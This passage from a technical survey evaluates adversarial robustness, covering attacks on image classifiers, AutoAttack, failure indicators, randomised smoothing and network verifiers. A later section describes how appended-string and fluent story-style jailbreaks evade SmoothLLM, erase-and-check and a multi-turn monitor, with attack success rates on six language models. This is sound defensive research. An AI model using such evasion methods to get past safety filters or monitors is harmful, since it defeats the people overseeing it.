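The new attacks defeated six of the defences completely and one partly. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up images before classifying them, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept on its own. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could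 not refute their developers' claims.

### AutoAttack

Writing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by hand. They had identified PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function as two reasons for its failures. That loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Its gradient is

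∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ,

where the z's are the model's raw scores and the sum runs over the wrong labels. If the model is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish and the computer may round the gradient to zero. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 can have this effect without changing a single label. A developer could thus raise the measured accuracy under PGD while the model stayed exactly as fragile as before.

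AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. It starts with large steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it resumes from the best point so far.
2. **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The basic version divides the lead of the correct label over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and puts a minus sign in front. For scores of 9, 6 and 3, the loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all scores are 1,000 times larger. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
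3. **FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the raw scores, so it can work where cross-entropy gives no direction.
4. **Square Attack** ignores gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually weaker than the others, but gradient masking does not stop it.

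Results for four of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested show why a single attack is not enough to measure robustness. The models come from research groups led by Carmon, Atzmon, Xiao and Chan. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
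| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

APGD-CE barely affected Atzmon's model because the gradient of the loss was almost always zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao's model, while Square Attack, which uses no gradient, did better than the other three attacks. On Chan's model, Square Attack alone would have given an estimate of 71% robust accuracy, but the true figure is below 1%.

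AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers for all but one of 49 models without random components. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. AutoAttack also gave a lower accuracy than published in all nine tests of models with random components. Croce and Hein found that several supposedly record-breaking defences were less robust than the adversarially trained model from 2018, which had 44.04% accuracy under attack.

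### Signs of a weak attack

An owner can often spot a weak attack without knowing how to build a better one. Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack works properly:

- FGSM breaks more images than PGD.
- An attack without access to the gradient breaks more images than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
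- A much larger budget does not lead to many more successes.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. This cannot be the model's true accuracy, because an attacker without limits could replace a frog with a truck.

In a transferred attack, which is a version of the second test, the evaluator makes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. The original paper on thermometer encoding reported such a test. Its white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, but images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced it to 67%, so the white-box attack was failing to find some adversarial examples.

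If adding more steps keeps lowering accuracy, the attack has not finished. Stable accuracy doesn't prove that it has, because the attack may be stuck. Croce and Hein found that PGD's progress usually levels off after a few steps.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such checks into six automatic indicators, each with a remedy.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
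|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use a smooth approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
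| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss function |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming mistake, in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. The choice of attack software can therefore change the result. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* (Pintor, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations.

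Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations were already suspect or known to be wrong, using 100 images each. At least one indicator raised a warning for every defence. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones. For one defence, the developers had run only 10 steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. APGD alone did not always reveal the problem. On a defence that uses JPEG compression, accuracy was 51% and 70% under its two versions but 1% under the repaired attack.

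### Current figures on RobustBench

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard that tests hardened models with AutoAttack. It lists the following top five for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, along with an ordinary model for comparison. The model names refer to network designs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
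| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% | 21.9% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 23.1% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 23.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |

The attack flips 1,997 of the first model's 9,368 correct answers, which gives the ASR of 21.3%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this model first. But Bunzel gives the MeanSparse model an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it ahead with an ASR of 19.6%. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

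A test on a few images is too imprecise to measure such small differences. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks on Carmon's model with 50 images and get an accuracy of 52%. The full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images gave 59.53%. The weaker attack gave the lower figure only because of the choice of images, since a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

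Robustness also costs more clean accuracy than the table suggests. The ordinary model in it is only 1.1 points more accurate than the most robust one, but Bunzel points out that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, a gap of 5.8 points. If every attack on that ordinary model succeeds, the formula for accuracy in use gives a break-even point of

(1 − p) × 99.5% = (1 − p) × 93.68% + p × 73.71%,

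or p ≈ 7.3%. The robust model gives more correct answers overall only if more than 7.3% of inputs are attacks. Few companies are likely to face such a rate, although a lower one may be enough if errors caused by attacks are especially costly.

### Whether AutoAttack still overestimates robustness

For models that meet RobustBench's rules, the remaining error is probably small. The leaderboard generally accepts only models that have useful gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop while classifying, which excludes the designs most likely to mask gradients. Its maintainers also ask outside researchers for stronger attacks and aim to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Carmon's model is still listed at 59.53%, the figure Croce and Hein published in 2020. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a separately designed attack called BETA matched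 AutoAttack on the leaderboard's top models but did not clearly beat it.

A proof can bound how much an attack overestimates a model's robust accuracy. One model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

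Pintor and colleagues are more sceptical. They ran the two APGD attacks on six hardened models, five of them available through RobustBench, and all six triggered the last indicator. On Carmon's model, for example, APGD-CE failed on 4 of 10 images even with an unlimited budget. This is a reason for caution about APGD, but it doesn't show how many more images a better attack would break at 8/255. The test also left out FAB and Square Attack. They mention another attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, that takes more computation and does somewhat better than the original.

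The evidence does not cover models that break the rules. An owner whose defence randomises or filters inputs needs an adaptive attack to measure robustness, as do developers of defences for language models.

### Accuracy curves and minimum distances

Testing at a single perturbation budget can hide differences between models. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack pushes nearly all ordinary image classifiers below 10% accuracy, which makes it useless for ranking them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how quickly each model's accuracy falls as the budget grows.

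A curve contains more information, but it does not say which model to choose when two curves cross. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, propose a score based on the lowest accuracy at which the model is still useful, τ. If a(δ) is accuracy under attack at budget δ, and D is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ, then

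EVP = ∫₀ᴰ a(δ) dδ.

The score is the area under the curve up to the point where the model stops being useful. In practice, evaluators measure accuracy at several budgets, count anything below τ as zero, and add up the areas between neighbouring points. Here are two invented models:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 65% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
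| Model B | 85% | 78% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 38% |

At 8/255, B looks far better. If the application needs an accuracy of at least 50%, B also has the higher EVP, with 601 against 395 (in percentage points times 1/255). If it needs at least 80%, A has the higher EVP, with 265 against 85, because B's accuracy falls below 80% under even a very weak attack. These areas are only rough because the steps are so wide. McCoppin and colleagues recommend much finer steps, which require many more attacks.

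Real CIFAR-10 models showed the same pattern, with budgets measured in the L2 norm. An ordinary model had the highest EVP when τ was above about 95%. When τ was between 85% and 95%, a model trained against small attacks had the highest EVP, and at lower thresholds models trained against larger attacks did better. An owner should therefore set τ according to the needs of the application before looking at the scores.

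Another approach is to measure the distance to the smallest change that fools the model on each image, which FAB searches for. Accuracy at budget δ is the share of images whose distance is greater than δ, so these distances give the whole accuracy curve. The average distance, counting images misclassified before any change as zero, equals the area under the whole curve, or EVP with τ = 0.

However, an average distance can obscure images that are misclassified after very small changes. Suppose the smallest change that causes an error is 4/255 on every image for one model, but 1/255 on half the images and 7/255 on the rest for another. Both models have an average distance of 4/255, but at a budget of 3/255 the first classifies every image correctly and the second only half of them. Attacks may also miss the smallest change that causes an error, so measured distances tend to be too large and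 make a model look more robust than it is.

### Small pixel changes and real attackers

Many critics doubt that these figures are very informative about real attacks. The cropping, masking and blurring that attackers used against the commercial phishing detector usually change many colour values by far more than 8/255. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform under real attacks.

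Eykholt and colleagues object mainly to the access that researchers grant the attacker. They discuss a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. In one version, a staff member needs to know roughly 24,700 of a week's access requests, but a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe only about 140. They argue that defenders should also get credit for blocking or noticing the steps that come before an attack, such as sending a model thousands of test queries.

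Robustness to small pixel changes also doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four models on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three hardened models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does help on average across all the types of image damage in the collection that includes the fog images.

RobustBench argues that this robustness is still interesting, citing research on its uses in security, in resisting unfamiliar kinds of change and in adapting models to new tasks. Such robustness also matters because an attacker who may make large changes may make small ones too, so widening the threat model cannot raise robust accuracy. A model that fails at 8/255 is therefore not safe from a stronger attacker with the same knowledge.

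An attack can lower a model's accuracy without access to its gradient. Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, lowered the accuracy of Carmon's hardened model from 89.69% to 66.63%, an ASR of 25.7%. It could use up to 5,000 queries per image, though, so a company that limits or monitors queries could make such an attack much harder.

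## Certified accuracy of image classifiers

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof for each image that no change within the budget alters the answer. Two main methods produce such proofs. Randomised smoothing takes the classifier's most common answer over noisy copies of the image, and it works with networks of any size. Network verifiers calculate the range of outputs a network can produce, and they work mainly on small networks.

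### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter start with an ordinary classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To label an image x, g adds random noise to every colour value, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + noise) = c).

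The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Suppose that f gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and that p is above one half. Then g returns the same label for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 this point is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

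The formula works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds largely overlap if d is small. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winning label loses the most votes when the boundary between f's labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves the winning label with at least 91% of the votes, and a shift of 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 its share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends. The proof covers the worst possible f, so it holds for any network.

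Nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy, so the evaluator has to estimate p. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often it returns that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

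With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, using the lower bound instead of 0.99 shortens the radius by less than 2%. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound is much looser, and the radius drops from 1.16 to about 1.0.

The number of votes also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.91, however robust the classifier is. Extra votes help very little, since certifying a radius of 2.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. An evaluator who wants larger radii has to use more noise.

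### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested three noise levels on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The table gives the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The zeros for σ = 0.25 occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95 at that noise level.

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
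|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls from 67% to 44%. (The paper's main table attributes the 19% at r = 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which must be a misprint because that noise level cannot certify anything beyond 1.91.)

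Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Correcting for this with Cohen and colleagues' formula lowers the 49% only to about 48%. The small number of photographs matters more, because it gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter one colour value by 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The attack on the panda picture changed about 150,000 colour values by 0.007 each, for a total length of 2.7. At that length, the certified accuracy is between 12% and 15%. A change of 8/255 in every value of such an image has a length of 12.2, far beyond any radius in the table. A certified radius of 1.0 covers a change to all values only if each moves by less than one step. An owner therefore cannot compare these percentages with the accuracies on RobustBench, which allow a change of up to 8/255 in every value.

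### Results since 2019

The results in the table came from a classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. Recent systems instead use an existing classifier and clean up its input. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes, they add noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and classify the result. This lets evaluators use much stronger classifiers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from one with 88.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with an 87-million-parameter classifier, and improves the certificates by training the classifier to handle the errors the denoiser introduces.

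Clean and certified accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, taking five votes per noisy image instead of one lowered clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy. Voting concentrates the predictions on the most common label, which helps certify images that the model usually classifies correctly.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These radii use the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An L1 radius is a weaker guarantee than an L2 radius of the same size, because it covers only some of the changes that the L2 radius covers.

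The new method is also nearly ten times faster, because rather than relying on vote counts alone, it approximates the network near each image by a linear function and calculates how noise would affect the result. If this approximation overstates p, the radius will be too large, and the 99.9% confidence bound of ordinary smoothing does not account for this error. The new method's certified accuracy falls only five points between radii of 0.5 and 3.0, while the earlier method's fell 41, which is a good reason to check some of the new certificates by counting votes.

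### Network verifiers

A verifier starts with the possible range of each input value and calculates the possible range of every later value, layer by layer. The simplest version, *interval bounds*, keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each value.

Take a tiny network with two inputs. An attacker can move x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 3. The network has two ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

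h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The correct label's lead over the wrong one is m = h₁ − h₂ − 1, so the network is robust here if m is always positive. The interval for h₁ runs from 5 to 9, and the interval for h₂ from 1 to 5. The lowest possible m appears to be 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, so the proof fails.

The network is still robust. The units h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 5, because the first requires x₁ to be 4 and the second requires it to be 6. Interval bounds lose this connection, but CROWN-family verifiers keep it by bounding each value with a linear formula in the inputs. Both units here always receive positive numbers, so m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 1.

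A linear formula can't describe a ReLU unit exactly when its input z can be either negative or positive, because the unit's output bends at zero. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1 and the lead is m = ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.25. A verifier that uses only the fact that ReLU(z) is never negative gets a lower bound of −0.25, which doesn't prove that the lead is positive. It can then consider negative and positive z separately. If z is negative, m = −0.5z + 0.25, and if z is positive, m = 0.5z + 0.25. Both are at least 0.25, so the lead is always positive.

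This splitting is called *branch and bound*. It can settle many problems that a single calculation leaves open, but splitting on 20 units can produce more than a million subcases. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the linear bounds first. In the last example, the bound ReLU(z) ≥ 0.5z would have proved the result without any splitting.

### VNN-COMP and the size of networks

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP on standard problems and hardware of equal cost. The competition compares their speed and the size of network they can handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The following results are from the 2025 edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). They are for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds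 with branch and bound. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 85% |
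| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem for image generators with up to 68 million parameters, because only five inputs could vary. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, every colour value could vary, and more than a third of the problems remained unsolved after 100 seconds each.

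A network's design also affects how hard its robustness is to prove. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models, have at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 60%. The competition also includes an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Proving robustness to changes across a whole photograph is already difficult for networks with a few million parameters, while smoothing works on systems more than 100 times as large.

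Verifiers can also be wrong. Another competitor, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 results must conflict. Under a scoring rule that tolerates tiny rounding differences, Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 incorrect results for NNV and none for α,β-CROWN. The errors may have occurred because one of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. An owner who relies on a verifier's proofs should at least run a strong attack on the inputs reported as robust.

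### The gap between proof and attack

On the CIFAR-100 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 50% of the 200 cases robust and found adversarial examples for 14.5%, so the robust share lies between 50% and 85.5%. It could not decide the other 71 cases, which make up the 35.5-point gap. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the images that a simple verifier could prove robust. For the MNIST model tested with AutoAttack, the gap was only 0.64 points.

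Loose proofs account for part of the gap. A verifier may run out of time before it has split the problem far enough. Smoothing can also certify too small a radius, because the radius depends only on the share of votes. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input, yet the formula certifies a radius close to zero.

The other source is missed attacks. Reportedly, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 problems have known adversarial examples. If that share held in 2025, about 36 problems had one, and α,β-CROWN missed about 7 of them. The α,β-CROWN developers also contributed SoundnessBench, a set of problems that all have counterexamples, some of them hard for PGD to find.

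When an attack fails beyond the certified radius, it is often hard to tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with changes larger than its certified radii. They found adversarial examples for 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. For about half of the images, the true safe distance is therefore less than double the certified one. For the others, either the true safe distance is at least double the certified one or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example.

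*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a gap of up to 30 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for a smoothed network intrusion detector. It attributes the gap to using only 200 votes, which makes the confidence bound cautious. That explanation is incomplete, because the test used transferred attacks, which may have missed some adversarial examples. The two figures also don't bound the same quantity, since the attack uses the L∞ norm and the certificate uses L2.

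An owner can narrow the gap by working on the undecided inputs. Giving the verifier more time may prove some of them robust, and a stronger attack may break others. If the stronger attack breaks many of them, much of the gap was due to the weakness of the original attack.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds only for the kind of change in its threat model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive changes, which add numbers to the input values. Cropping a picture or covering part of it can easily exceed the certified distance. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotation, shifts of the image and other transformations, according to *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). Proofs for realistic changes can still cover only a very narrow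 range. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns a moving camera, and its examples of allowed movements are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g. If an owner certifies g but saves money by running f once per image, the deployed model has no certificate. Even if the deployed system takes a vote, it differs from the g in the proof, because it uses a limited number of copies and abstains when the result is close. An attacker can find a change within the certified radius that brings the vote near 50%. The system will then rarely return a wrong label, but it may often refuse to answer. Frequent refusals may be a serious failure for a content filter or an identity check.

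Smoothing also takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet photograph using 100 noisy copies, and the system abstained on 12% of photographs. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1% but took 15 seconds per photograph. Certifying a photograph using 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. At these speeds, a service with ten million requests a month would need about 17 days of computing time to label them using 100 copies each and about 35 years to certify them all, so most owners could certify only a test set.

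A test-set certificate does not apply to new images. If a live image has its own certificate, with a radius larger than the attacker's budget, no attacker within that budget can have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, since g may also have mislabelled the original image.

A single certified accuracy can hide differences between classes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* cites earlier work showing that smoothing shrinks some decision regions, which makes accuracy uneven across classes. An owner should therefore check certified accuracy separately for each important class.

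### Certificates for language models

Text has no natural counterpart to the L2 distance, so certificates for language models depend on assumptions about how a jailbreak is built. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined several defences that rely on such assumptions in *Breaking the Assumptions*. The two closest to smoothing, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, are designed for attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request. GCG, a well-known attack of this type, uses the model's gradient to find a string, often meaningless to a reader, that makes the model comply.

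SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, generates a response to every copy and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. Its guarantee assumes that the attack fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. If a is the chance that the random changes neutralise the attack in one copy, the chance that the defence succeeds is

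Σ C(N, t) aᵗ(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, this gives 99% for a = 0.8 but only 3% for a = 0.2. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters in a 200-character prompt, an attack that still works after any 20 changes has a = 0, and adding copies will not help.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. An evaluator can count the votes that determine p, but k depends on the attack, which may be one that nobody has seen yet. There are also very few votes, because each one requires a full response from a language model. Pratap and colleagues note that at the usual 95% confidence level, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show that the winning outcome's true share is above one half.

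Erase-and-check has a firmer guarantee. It deletes the prompt's last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on every version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions will be the original request. The defence therefore detects such attacks at least as often as the filter detects unaltered harmful requests. Its developers reported certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two different filters.

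Neither assumption holds for rephrased attacks. For example, a jailbreak may ask for forbidden instructions as part of a story about plane-crash survivors. The story remains intelligible after a few letters are changed, and removing its ending would not expose a plain request. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models, with SmoothLLM set to ten copies. An automated judge scored the responses, and three people checked a subset. The figures are attack success rates.

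| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

Neither defence made a clear difference on average. The mean attack success rate against erase-and-check was the same whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the explanation that these attacks have no removable ending. The certificates remain valid because the attacks fall outside their threat models.

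Pratap and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that defences can make models less safe. They cite the rise in Phi-4's ASR from 24% to 38%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and they made 30 comparisons. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it should never raise the ASR, yet DeepSeek's rose from 0% to 11%. Random variation between runs or a problem in the set-up must explain that rise, and could also explain Phi-4's. However, nobody had adapted the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker might achieve higher rates.

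A third kind of guarantee covers attacks spread over several messages. A monitor scores each message and raises an alarm once enough evidence of harm has accumulated. Pratap and colleagues used a stopping rule that is provably close to the fastest possible if the scores tend to rise once an attack begins. When each message looked harmless, the scores hardly rose, and the monitor raised an alarm in only about 12% of successful jailbreaks.

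Network verifiers can handle text too, but only for very small models. In VNN-COMP's safeNLP problems, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels the list. The designers generate variants of a sentence, including rephrasings by another language model, and find the smallest box containing all their numbers. The verifier checks every point in the box. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rephrasing the designers did not generate may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

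## Estimates from random sampling

If a model is too large for a verifier, an evaluator can test it at many random points and extrapolate from the results. A random sample rarely contains the worst case, so the evaluator has to estimate what a much larger sample would contain. This estimate can be too high or too low, whereas an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy and a valid proof can only underestimate it.

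### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an attacker has to move an image before the classifier's answer changes. The reasoning also works for a hiker. If you stand 200 metres above the sea and no slope around you is steeper than 20%, the shore is at least a kilometre away. For a classifier, the height is the correct label's lead over a rival label, and the slope is the rate at which that lead can shrink as the image changes:

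safe distance = lead / maximum slope.

With a lead of 2 and a maximum slope of 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can make the rival win. Weng and colleagues prove this, but nobody can calculate the maximum slope of a large network exactly. CLEVER estimates it in five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a fixed distance of the image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the lead at each point, and keep the largest gradient norm (the steepest slope) in the batch.
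3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory allows three families of distributions for the maxima of large samples, and this is the only one with a hard upper limit. That limit is the estimated maximum slope.
5. Divide the lead by the estimated maximum slope.

If any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, the evaluator repeats the procedure for every wrong label and takes the lowest score. The fourth step matters because the steepest sampled slope is usually below the true maximum. If the steepest sampled slope were 3.6 and the fitted limit 4, using the limit would lower the score from 0.56 to 0.5.

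Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which the C&W attack fooled three ImageNet classifiers. An attack's distance is an upper bound on the true safe distance, so a valid lower bound cannot exceed it. The table gives average L2 distances for 100 images, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the attacker's target.

| Network | Distance found by C&W | CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack's distance |
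|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The last column counts definite errors, although the averages look plausible. For nearly a quarter of the images, the attack fooled Inception-v3 at a distance that was safe according to CLEVER. Weng and colleagues note that the score was only slightly too high in these cases, but a stronger attack might still reveal more errors. The order of the three networks by CLEVER score is also the reverse of their order by attack distance, although the attack distances are so similar that their order may be due to chance.

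Under the L∞ norm, the score never exceeded the size of the change an attack used to fool the network. The score was about 0.002 for all three networks, while the better of two attacks needed changes of between 0.010 and 0.012. Either the score was too low or the attacks missed much smaller changes that would have worked.

### Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER

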